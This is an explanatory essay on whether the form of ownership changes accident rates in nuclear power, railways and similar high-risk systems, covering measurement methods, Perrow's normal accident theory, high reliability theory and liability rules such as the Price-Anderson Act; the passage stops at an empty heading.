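# Does ownership change accident rates in complex, high-risk technologies?

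## Owners, operators and how accident rates are compared

Governments, for-profit companies and nonprofits have all run technology whose failures can kill many people. Nuclear reactors have changed owners while operating, Britain and Japan sold their national railways, and hospitals with different legal forms treat similar patients in the same city. The companies that build the most capable AI models now differ in legal form too. The question is whether the same reactor, railway or AI laboratory would have had fewer accidents in the same years under a different owner. Nobody can observe this directly, because each system has only one ownership arrangement at a time.

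"Owner" covers several legal arrangements. A government owner holds the system for the state and answers to ministers or legislators. One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal corporation that runs several nuclear plants. An investor-owned company, such as Exelon, an American power company that made a business of buying reactors, belongs to shareholders, who receive its profits and can replace its directors. A nonprofit, such as the large American hospital group Mayo Clinic, may earn a surplus but has no shareholders to pay it to. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Some owners combine these forms, as when a nonprofit controls a for-profit company.

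### What else changes in a sale

A sale rarely changes only the owner. The operator, the way prices are set and the safety regulator often change around the same time, so a claim that "privatisation" made something safer or more dangerous is usually about the combined effect of all these changes.

The operator is the organisation that runs the system day to day. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, assembled forty years of monthly data on American reactors. For most of the reactors, the owner and the operator were the same company. A few had several owners, usually with the majority owner operating the plant, and a few owners had hired an outside company to run theirs. If the accident rate changes after an owner hires an outside operator, the owner can't directly explain the change.

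The way electricity is priced determines who bears the cost when a reactor is idle. Under the traditional American arrangement, a regulator sets prices so that the utility recovers its operating costs and earns a return on its capital. When a reactor is down, the utility runs plants that are more expensive to operate, and customers cover the difference. A merchant generator sells at market prices and is not compensated for lost sales. Davis and Wolfram calculate that a typical 2,000-megawatt plant earns $120,000 for each extra hour it runs when the price is $60 per megawatt-hour. Pricing can also change without a sale of the plant. From 1988, Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, earned a fixed rate for every kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and output rose substantially under the same owner.

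Between 1999 and 2007 American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to merchant generators. Most of these sales were between investor-owned companies, so the form of ownership stayed the same, but the firm in charge, the pricing and the fleet size changed together. By 2009 the average reactor shared its operator with more than six others, up from fewer than three before the sales. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) describes her results as the joint effect of new owners and the end of price regulation, because her data can't separate the two.

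In Britain, railway ownership changed while the safety regulator was growing. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail, the state operator, into about 100 organisations and privatised them, as Andrew Evans of Imperial College London describes in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). In a review for the OECD, *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), Evans puts the Railway Inspectorate's staff at about 35 through the 1980s, about 70 just before privatisation, and five or six times the 1980s level by the mid-2000s. Part of the early increase was a response to previous accidents. A good British safety record therefore can't be credited to private ownership without ruling out the effect of the extra inspectors.

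### Accident rates

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by a measure of activity. Suppose railway operator A has 12 accidents in a year over 60 million train-kilometres, and operator B has 5 over 10 million. A's rate is 0.2 accidents per million train-kilometres, and B's is 0.5. A has more than twice as many accidents as B, but its rate is 60% lower.

For reactors, the usual denominator is the reactor-year, which is one reactor in existence for one year. American reactors had 831 "scrams" (sudden automatic shutdowns) from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor-year by Davis and Wolfram's calculation.

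An accident rate depends on which events are counted and what the count is divided by, and either choice can favour one owner. The reactors that changed hands in the United States ran considerably more afterwards, which left more hours in which something could go wrong during operation. A count per reactor-year is therefore a harder test for their new owners than a count per kilowatt-hour. Evans prefers counting accidents to counting deaths because deaths are not independent of one another, and a single collision can kill dozens and dominate the total for a decade. Injuries are an even worse measure because railways define them differently, change the definitions and leave many out of the record. For this reason, Evans concentrates on fatalities and fatal accidents when he reviews railway risk elsewhere.

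### Precursor events

Disasters are too rare to compare in this way. No American reactor melted down under either group of owners in the decade after the sales. Researchers therefore count precursor events, which are minor failures that could have led to something much worse.

The most developed system belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator. Since 1979 the NRC has searched reactor operating records for events that could have led to severe core damage if additional failures had occurred. Its staff calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong, and usually count an event as a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million. Hunter (2025) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. The staff selected 24 for analysis,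 and nine met the threshold. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no report.

Researchers can count these precursors, but a count doesn't reflect how serious each one was. Of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two account for about 65% of the total risk and the other 72 for about 35%, so each serious precursor carried, on average, more than sixty times the risk of an ordinary one. An owner with five ordinary precursors therefore looks worse in a count than an owner with one serious precursor, even though the first owner is probably much safer.

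Counts for a single plant also fluctuate. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, had one precursor on record before 2024, from 1993, and then had three in a single year. That increase alone does not show that the plant had become four times as dangerous. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose was to evaluate the risk from all operating plants together over a given period, not to grade individual plants.

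A more serious difficulty is that small events may not indicate the risk of large ones. Hausman counted unplanned power changes, fires, radiation exposure of workers and the regulator's more serious enforcement actions. She presumes that these rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe, which she says cannot be measured directly. This presumption is reasonable but unproven. It looks weakest for system accidents, in which several small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, because nobody can list in advance the events that lead up to them. Even a scram is ambiguous, since it shows both that something went wrong and that the protective equipment worked. Davis and Wolfram call scrams a highly imperfect measure of safety.

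### Why a raw comparison of owners misleads

Ranking owners by accident rate is a mistake even if the accident counts are reliable, because different owners run different things.

The American reactors are a fairly favourable case for comparing owners. The reactors that utilities sold were similar in average size, age and construction cost to the ones they kept. But the mix of designs and manufacturers differed, and the sold reactors were mainly in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the others were in the South. The sold reactors had also performed worse beforehand. Ten reactors had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and seven of those later changed hands. Such differences produce selection bias, which arises when the systems that get a new owner already differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. This bias can make a buyer look good just for picking the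 best plants, or look bad even after improving the worst ones. It is less of a concern for the American sales because state policy drove them. Davis and Wolfram note that reactors were sold in all but one of the states whose regulators had started a sell-off of power plants, which left little room for cherry-picking.

Railways in different countries are much harder to compare. Passenger trains made up 12% of train-kilometres in the United States in the early 2000s and 90% on Japan's main network, so the two systems face different dangers. Countries also differ in which accidents they record. Across the five countries and the European Union in the OECD review, recorded train accidents ranged from 1.3 per 100 million train-kilometres in Japan to more than 700. That gap is too large to be a real difference in safety. Evans attributes most of it to the differences in recording and warns readers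 not to rank the railways on these figures.

Reporting can also differ between owners within one country. Elvik, whose survey of transport deregulation the OECD review quotes, points out that many incident reports may be a sign of high concern for safety, which one would expect to go with fewer accidents. French nuclear stations provide some evidence for this worry. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers there comply better with the reporting rules but did not affect the care they took over safety, so event counts alone would have made the monitored plants appear to be getting less safe.

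Under-reporting does little harm to a comparison if it is constant and equal across owners, but it can distort the comparison if reporting changes when a plant is sold. In the United States, both utilities and merchant generators must report reactor status to the safety regulator, which is a strength of the nuclear data. Costs and staffing are harder to compare because only utilities file a detailed annual form with the federal energy regulator. Davis and Wolfram could track employment before and after the sale at only six of the sold plants.

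### Difference-in-differences

One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose some reactors get a new owner and others do not, and both groups have the following numbers of unplanned shutdowns per reactor-year:

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors that changed owner | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Reactors that did not | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The reactors that were sold improved by 0.4 (top row), but the others improved by 0.2 with no new owner, presumably because of better equipment or tighter rules everywhere. Difference-in-differences subtracts that common improvement (−0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2) and so attributes half of the sold reactors' improvement to the sale. Someone who looked only at the "after" column would conclude that ownership makes no difference, and someone who looked only at the top row would attribute the full 0.4 to the new owners.

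The correction can be large in practice. Davis and Wolfram first compared the output of sold and unsold reactors month by month and found the sold ones ahead by 6.5 percentage points of capacity. When they also allowed for each reactor's own usual performance, the estimate rose to 10.4 points, because the sold reactors had started from behind. (This is a result about output, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same.)

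The method assumes that without the sales the two groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption could fail if the utilities sold after an unusually bad spell, since performance tends to recover afterward under any owner. The long outages of 1996–1998 raise this concern, but Davis and Wolfram's output result held when they excluded the affected reactors. The assumption could also fail if the unsold reactors copied the new owners' practices, which would make the estimate too small. The method also can't separate the effect of new ownership from the effect of new prices if both began at the same time.

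### Extrapolating the earlier trend

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that kept its old owner. When a government sells a whole national railway, no such group exists, so researchers have to compare the railway with its own past. A simple before-and-after comparison makes almost any new owner look good, because railways were getting safer anyway. Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, estimates that the rate of fatal train accidents fell by 5.4% a year between 1990 and 2017, or 77% over the whole period. An owner who took over halfway through and only continued this trend would have appeared to improve safety greatly.

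Researchers estimate the accident trend under the old owner and project it past the sale. In the model Evans applies to Japan, the expected number of accidents in year *t* is α × *k* × e^(β*t*), where *k* is the number of train-kilometres that year, α sets the general level and β is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the railway is improving. He then checks whether the model fits the accident record better if α or β can change at the date of the sale. If neither change improves the fit, there is no sign that the sale made a difference.

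Suppose a state railway has 10 accidents per 100 million train-kilometres in its last year, and the rate has been falling by 5% a year. If that trend continued, the rate five years later would be 10 × 0.95⁵, or about 7.7. If the private railway records 8.5, its rate is lower than the state railway ever achieved but about 10% above the trend. Chance could easily produce that gap in a single year. On a railway that runs 200 million train-kilometres a year, it is the difference between 17 accidents and an expected 15.5. One year's figures therefore have little statistical power, or ability to detect a real effect.

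Elvik considers a continuation of the past trend perhaps the most reasonable guess at what would have happened otherwise, provided that trend is described adequately. That condition is hard to meet. Improvement may slow once the cheap safety measures are all in place, which would make a new owner look worse than it is, while a new signalling system that was coming anyway would make it look better. Small errors in the trend also compound. In the example above, a decline of 4% a year instead of 5% raises the benchmark after ten years from 6.0 to 6.6, enough to turn an apparent failure into a modest success.

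## What normal accident theory says about owners

The methods described so far assume that an owner can change the accident rate. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, argued that in some technologies part of the rate is beyond any owner's control. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and his 1984 book gave normal accident theory its name. Perrow still thought it matters who runs a dangerous system, and his argument doesn't imply otherwise.

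### Complexity and coupling

Perrow summarised the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. His premise is that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures have gaps and operators make mistakes, so engineers add backups and alarms, which cope with most single failures. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer anticipated and no training manual covers. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident. How prone a technology is to such accidents depends on two properties.

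Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can turn up somewhere that seems unrelated. Operators of complex systems also depend on indirect information. For example, they can't look inside a running reactor. Perrow calls systems without these features linear. On an assembly line, for instance, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

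Tight coupling means there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The steps can't wait or change order, and substitutes exist only if the designers provided them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another dean can stand in for an absent one and staff can delay or retract a bad decision.

Perrow combines the two properties in a chart, of which these are some of the entries:

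| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, space missions, chemical plants |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research and development firms |

System accidents are most likely in the top right cell. Railways are in the top left, so if the chart is right, better management should be able to prevent most railway accidents, and ownership could make a large difference to how many occur. It could make somewhat less difference for reactors and space missions. Research and development firms, the chart's nearest entry to an AI laboratory, are complex but have slack.

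A technology's place on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft out of each other's way. Perrow thinks American power reactors are more dangerous than they had to be, because the industry scaled up a compact naval design to save money. He reports that Canada's reactors are more forgiving but much less efficient. Whoever chooses and pays for the technology therefore has some influence over how prone it is to system accidents.

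### Three Mile Island

Metropolitan Edison, an investor-owned utility, ran the plant, and the engineering firm Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor. Pressurised water carried heat out of the core in one loop of pipes. This loop heated water in a second loop, producing steam that drove the turbine. Perrow counts four failures on 28 March 1979. *Book Review*, a summary of his book for an Ohio University course, gives the sequence and timings.

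About a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purified the second loop, and probably set off a false control signal. The pumps feeding that loop stopped, and so did the turbine. The reactor had already shut down twelve times because of feedwater problems, including three times on one day in December 1978, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

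Emergency pumps started, but the valves on their pipes were closed. Workers had shut them for maintenance two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have revealed the mistake. The operator confirmed that the pumps were running, but eight minutes passed before anyone found that the valves were closed.

The reactor shut down automatically because no heat was leaving through the second loop. A core keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out some coolant. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow counts at least eleven earlier failures of this kind of valve at other plants. At one of them, Davis-Besse in Ohio, the operators found the faulty valve in 1977 and bypassed it before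 the core was damaged, although that reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity.

The fourth failure was in an indicator light. The plant had added it after the relief valve failed once before, but the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut while 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total, escaped over 140 minutes.

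All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds, and the operators then made things worse by following their training. Pressure in the core was low, but the tank that regulates pressure seemed to be filling up. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, because a full tank could not absorb shocks that could break the pipes. They therefore cut back the emergency injection of water, which the core badly needed, and more than half of the core melted. In Perrow's account, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was wrong in time to save the rest.

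Tight coupling left the operators little time. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in competing designs. The design also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which spared the owner expensive downtime. Babcock & Wilcox gave up that advantage after the accident.

Perrow says that the accident "was not a preventable one", but his own article contains a good deal of evidence that it was. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power corporation, had described almost exactly this sequence in a report that reached the safety regulator in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. After the Davis-Besse accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers against cutting back the injection. Staff passed the memo around for months, and the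 company sent it out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after he wrote it.

Perrow replies that warnings are obvious only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and operators had to decide about the injection before they could know which kind of leak they had. The revised instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later and had to be partly reversed. This is a good defence of the operators, but a weaker one of Babcock & Wilcox, which had a specific warning about a specific mistake, or of a utility that had let the relief valve leak for weeks.

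In the encyclopedia article, Perrow concedes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed by the possibility that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. This is easier to defend than the claim that nobody could have prevented this particular accident, because it concerns what would happen over a long period at any plant of this type.

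### A floor under the accident rate

Perrow contrasts system accidents with component failure accidents, which are preventable in principle because their causes have foreseeable consequences. He considers component failure accidents vastly more common, even in complex and tightly coupled systems. Nothing in the theory implies that they are inevitable or that different owners will have equal numbers of them. The theory implies only that total accidents can't fall to zero, because some system accidents will happen however well an operator behaves.

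The minimum accident rate need not be the same for every owner. In a pure system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong or was in a hurry. But Perrow adds that production pressure, the push to deliver output on time at the expense of care, makes small failures more frequent, which gives them more chances to combine.

Accidents can be inevitable in the long run and still be far more frequent under some operators than others. Suppose an accident requires four safeguards to be out of order at once, and each is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others. All four are then out of order together 0.01⁴ of the time, or one moment in 100 million. If a hurried operator lets each figure rise to 2%, an accident becomes sixteen times as likely. A careful operator who gets each down to 0.5% makes it one-sixteenth as likely, though still possible. These numbers are only an illustration,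 because real failures are often not independent. A single skimped maintenance budget can affect all four safeguards.

Perrow also uses the label "system accident" sparingly. He reviews the best-known disasters since his book came out in 1984: the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He judges that none was truly a system accident, because people made large mistakes in every case and all four disasters were clearly avoidable. Two of the operators were governments (the United States and the Soviet Union) and two were investor-owned businesses (Union Carbide and Exxon). Four famous disasters can't show which kind of owner is safer, but they suggest that an owner could prevent most of the accidents people fear.

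### Perrow on private owners

Perrow favoured public over private operators for decades. In the 1981 article he suggested that the US Navy may pay more attention to quality control than the private businesses that ran most American nuclear plants. He listed this with other ways to reduce ordinary accidents, such as better training and real financial liability, but he thought none of them could eliminate normal accidents. He also declined to single out Metropolitan Edison, whose long list of faulty equipment he considered fairly normal for complex industrial and military systems.

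By the time of *Accidents, Normal* he was more critical of private ownership. He writes that more of the risky systems in the United States are now "privatized systems with competitive demands to run them hotter, faster, bigger", and names privatisation, global competition and deregulated markets as sources of growing production pressure. His main example is the petrochemical industry, where he attributes a rise in accidents to plants giving their most dangerous maintenance work to outside contractors, whose employees had less experience and training. These workers' deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics, so plants could look safer than they were. However, this is an effect of contracting out the work, which a government owner can also do.

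Perrow made his most direct statement about ownership after the Fukushima disaster. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) calls nuclear safety "problematic when nuclear plants are in private hands" because private firms have an incentive to resist effective regulation and often the political power to do it. He tells of an American senator who received large donations from the nuclear industry and threatened to halve the regulator's budget unless it inspected plants less often, which it then did. He writes that European plants, which he describes as generally part of a state-run industry, "appear to be safer" than privately owned and poorly regulated ones in the United States, Japan and elsewhere.

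Perrow offers no accident rates for this comparison, and the countries differ in reactor design and reporting as well as in ownership. He criticises India and Japan for placing their nuclear safety regulators under the ministries that promote nuclear power, but India's nuclear plants belong to the government, so that example counts against the comparison. A state that owns reactors can have its own reasons to keep the regulator weak. His remark about Europe is best read as an informed opinion, and the mechanism he describes mainly concerns the independence of regulators.

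This mechanism is also separate from normal accident theory. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, an essay on Perrow's later work, points out that complexity and coupling play only an incidental role in his account of failing regulators. He explains their failures by interests and political power. He is as harsh about government bodies, such as the US disaster relief agency, as he is about companies. A reader could therefore accept his account of reactors and reject his claims about private owners, or the reverse.

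Perrow criticises private ownership, but the last lines of the 1999 edition of his book attribute the problems to technological and economic systems that elites have built and could change or abandon, not to "individual motives, individual errors, or even political ideologies". *normal accidents*, a web page from the internet research centre CAIDA, reproduces the passage. It implies that replacing greedy managers with public-spirited ones would not be enough. Owners could still matter, because an economic system includes ownership and competition. Just before this passage, Perrow doubts that either "military superiority" or "private profits" are worth the risks, so his criticism also applies to governments.

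### High reliability theory

The main rival view came from a group of American researchers that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick. They studied organisations that did dangerous work every day and rarely had a serious accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), says they assumed that well-designed and well-managed organisations can compensate for human frailties and act more rationally than the individuals in them. The researchers credited the good safety records to factors such as leaders who put safety first, constant training, backup equipment and people, and learning from small errors.

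The theory concerns how an organisation behaves and does not rank types of owner. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in a study of flight operations on aircraft carriers, name three cases, not all with the same owner: the US Navy's carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, the investor-owned Californian utility. If all three deserve their reputation, a profit-seeking owner can reach the same standard as a government, but one company is too few to show whether such owners typically do.

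Ownership may have mattered less for these three organisations than their protection from conflicts between safety and other goals. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the organisations in this literature were unusually well protected from such conflicts. Earlier researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. In air traffic control, safety is much of the reason the organisation exists. A company that competes on cost and innovation lacks this protection, as does a carrier at war or a space agency with a launch schedule to meet. On this view, a government operator under pressure could be more dangerous than a private one with time to spare.

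Some researchers also question the good safety records themselves. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that almost any hazardous organisation still allowed to operate would pass this test, and argue that accident rates should be compared instead. By that measure, they say, carrier landings are relatively dangerous. They add that air traffic control and carrier operations are poor counterexamples to Perrow because they are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

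The two theories also disagree about who should make decisions. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central control, because a response must be fast and only those at the top can see the whole system. He argued that complexity calls for local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. He doubted that an organisation could have both. The high reliability researchers replied that an aircraft carrier does, because the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this sailor can only abort the landing, which is nearly always safe. A reactor operator at Three Mile Island had no such option, since both more water and less water seemed dangerous.

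### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew were counterproductive. Sagan attributed this to the limits of human reasoning under uncertainty and the interests of groups within the military. He later argued that backup and safety devices can do more harm than good.

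This case involved no shareholders or competitors, yet according to Perrow, safety still lost out to group interests, production pressure and "macho" values. Government ownership therefore does not remove the pressures that Perrow elsewhere blames on privatisation. It may still reduce them, but Sagan's evidence can't settle that because no company has ever run a nuclear arsenal for comparison.

How alarming Sagan's near misses are depends on what one expected. Leveson and colleagues note that they could be read as evidence of good luck or of strong defences, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. Perrow was also judging a book that supported his own theory.

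### Is redundancy the only remedy?

Perrow's pessimism rests partly on the claim that safety devices add complexity. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argues that ordinary precautions may create new kinds of accident, as at Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

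Dulac and colleagues accept this as an argument against redundancy, meaning duplicate parts that take over when one fails. But they deny that it shows accidents are inevitable, because redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or add interlocks that block dangerous combinations of actions. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink.

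The criticism is right about engineering but somewhat unfair to Perrow. Dulac and colleagues say that redundancy is the only engineering solution he considers, yet his encyclopedia article recommends redesigning some systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He also proposes smaller plants, sites further from cities, and storing spent nuclear fuel somewhere other than on top of the reactor. But Perrow thinks some technologies would remain so dangerous even after such changes that society should abandon them, while Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually do the same basic job at an acceptable risk.

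Both sides agree that safer designs are often less efficient, and owners decide how much efficiency to give up for safety. A reactor that gives operators more time to react, or a chemical plant with smaller stocks of toxic chemicals, earns less or costs more to build. If Dulac and colleagues are right, much of what looks like an unavoidable minimum accident rate results from such decisions by owners, designers and regulators.

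### Can accident rates refute the theory?

Leveson and colleagues try to refute Perrow's chart with accident rates. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous part of the chart but have very few accidents, while mining and many manufacturing plants, which Perrow rates as less complex or less tightly coupled, have many. But Perrow predicts that accidents in mines and factories will mostly be preventable component failures, and does not suggest they will be rare. Leveson and colleagues also misplace some of the evidence by counting chemical plants as manufacturing, whereas Perrow puts them next to nuclear plants.

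In a footnote in his book, Perrow admits that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If he called a system linear because it had few accidents, then his chart can't explain why it has few accidents.

In 1981 Perrow predicted about sixteen serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States over the next five years. That period covered roughly 400 reactor-years, so he expected one for every 25 reactor-years. No American power reactor melted down in those five years, so his prediction would have been badly wrong if it meant meltdowns. But the American regulator counts far milder events as precursors, and it recorded 74 of them in the ten years to 2024. With somewhat under a hundred reactors operating, that is about one for every 13 reactor-years, so by that standard his figure looks too low.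 Perrow didn't define a near accident precisely enough to decide between these readings.

Even with a precise definition, system accidents are too rare for anyone to learn much from a single owner's record. Suppose the true rate is one per 1,000 reactor-years. A company that runs 20 reactors for 25 years accumulates 500 reactor-years, and its chance of having no system accident is e^(−0.5), or 61%. A company with twice that accident rate would still have a 37% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a company is safer than its rivals, and even weaker evidence that it has found a way to eliminate system accidents.

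Perrow's theory does not imply that different owners would have equal total accident rates, so a difference between two owners would not refute it. Such a difference could only count against the argument that the theory makes ownership irrelevant. To test the theory properly, researchers would measure the complexity and coupling of individual plants from their designs, without looking at their accident records, and then check whether the more complex and tightly coupled plants had more system accidents. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker did something like this for petrochemical plants in 1999 and that their results supported him. To find out what ownership adds, researchers would have to compare plants with similar complexity and coupling but different owners.

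## Why an owner might run a dangerous system more or less safely

Perrow allows that some operators have more accidents than others, but his theory doesn't explain which kind of owner should do better. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several conflicting answers, which differ mostly over who bears the cost of an accident and who keeps the money saved by skipping a precaution.

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would do $10 billion of harm to people outside the company. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance and so save $50 million a year in expected harm. Society would gain $20 million a year on balance, so the plant ought to have the measure. (The 1% is only for easy arithmetic. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, cite an official estimate of 0.03%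 a year for a meltdown at an American reactor.)

### Owners who can't pay for the harm

An owner that had to pay for all the harm would spend $30 million to save $50 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why many owners wouldn't. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay the full amount a court orders. An owner with $1 billion treats a $10 billion judgment as a $1 billion one, because it can't lose more than it has. The safety measure would reduce its expected liability from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the owner declines to spend $30 million on it.

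In Shavell's model, an owner chooses a level of care *x*, measured by its cost, and the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as care rises. The best level for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, where *L* is the harm. A risk-neutral owner whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. Care therefore rises with the owner's assets, and an owner with very few assets takes none. In the example, the measure is worth its $30 million cost to the owner once the owner has $6 billion to lose, since half a percent of $6 billion is $30 million.

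The same owner may also build a plant that nobody should build. Suppose the plant earns $60 million a year before accident costs. Even with the safety measure, it imposes $80 million a year in safety spending and expected harm, so society is better off without it. Because the owner faces only $10 million of expected liability, it builds the plant.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability an owner pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If courts counted the safety measure as proper care, buying it would remove the owner's whole expected liability under a negligence rule, instead of half under strict liability. The measure would then be worthwhile for an owner with $3 billion, but still not for one with $1 billion.

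Governments can also require owners to insure against the full harm. In the example, fair insurance costs $100 million a year without the measure and $50 million with it. If the insurer can check that the measure is in place, the owner buys it to get the lower premium. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same with or without the measure, and the owner has less reason to take care than an uninsured owner, who could lose its own $1 billion. Shavell suggests that insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators. This limitation is serious because poor training contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

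Regulators can instead set a minimum level of assets or specify the safety measures themselves. A minimum asset requirement is crude because it can exclude a small firm that would have run the plant well. Shavell (2005) also notes this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

The judgment-proof problem depends on how much an owner has to lose, whatever its legal form. A nonprofit with a small endowment has as little to lose as a small company, and a wealthy company may have more reason to be careful than either.

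### The cap on nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act limits what American reactor owners pay for an accident, even if they could afford more. Congress passed it in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors and to guarantee victims some compensation. In 2024, Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for a nuclear accident. The owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the layers provide $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Above that amount the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. The Code of Federal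 Regulations' *Title 10* limits an owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, and owners must show every year that they could pay.

Under these rules, insurers would pay the first $500 million of a $10 billion disaster, and the owners of 95 reactors would split the other $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. The company whose reactor failed would pay the same rate as everyone else. If it owned only that reactor, halving the risk would save it $500,000 a year, one-tenth of what the firm with $1 billion to lose would save. The victims would receive full compensation, but the owner would have very little financial reason to prevent the disaster.

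A company with 20 reactors would pay $2 billion after the same disaster, so the measure would save it $10 million a year in expected payments. The scheme therefore gives owners of large fleets more reason to take care than it gives owners of a single plant.

Private insurance adds little to the incentive. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. Dubin and Rothwell report that insurers in the 1980s could reduce a plant's premium by up to 20% for good safety performance. A 20% discount would now be worth about $220,000 a year.

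After Three Mile Island, the regulator required safety systems but set no deadline for installing them. Dubin and Rothwell calculated how long a typical utility would wait. Raising the maximum payment per reactor from $5 million to $105 million shortened the calculated wait only from 3.8 years to 3.4. Adding a 30% discount on the higher payment for owners who installed the systems cut it to about half a year. These figures depend on assumed costs and probabilities, but they illustrate why charging safer owners less may matter more than the size of the shared bill. Today's payments are much larger, but owners still share them equally.

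Critics of the Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it pays victims more reliably and quickly than ordinary lawsuits might. The cap could matter in a very large accident. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

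The Act treats the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites differently. The government covers their entire liability to the public, whatever their legal form. It can fine them for breaking safety rules, but a nonprofit contractor's fines can't exceed its management fee under the contract. A nonprofit therefore has less to lose from fines than a for-profit contractor.

### Quality that no contract can specify

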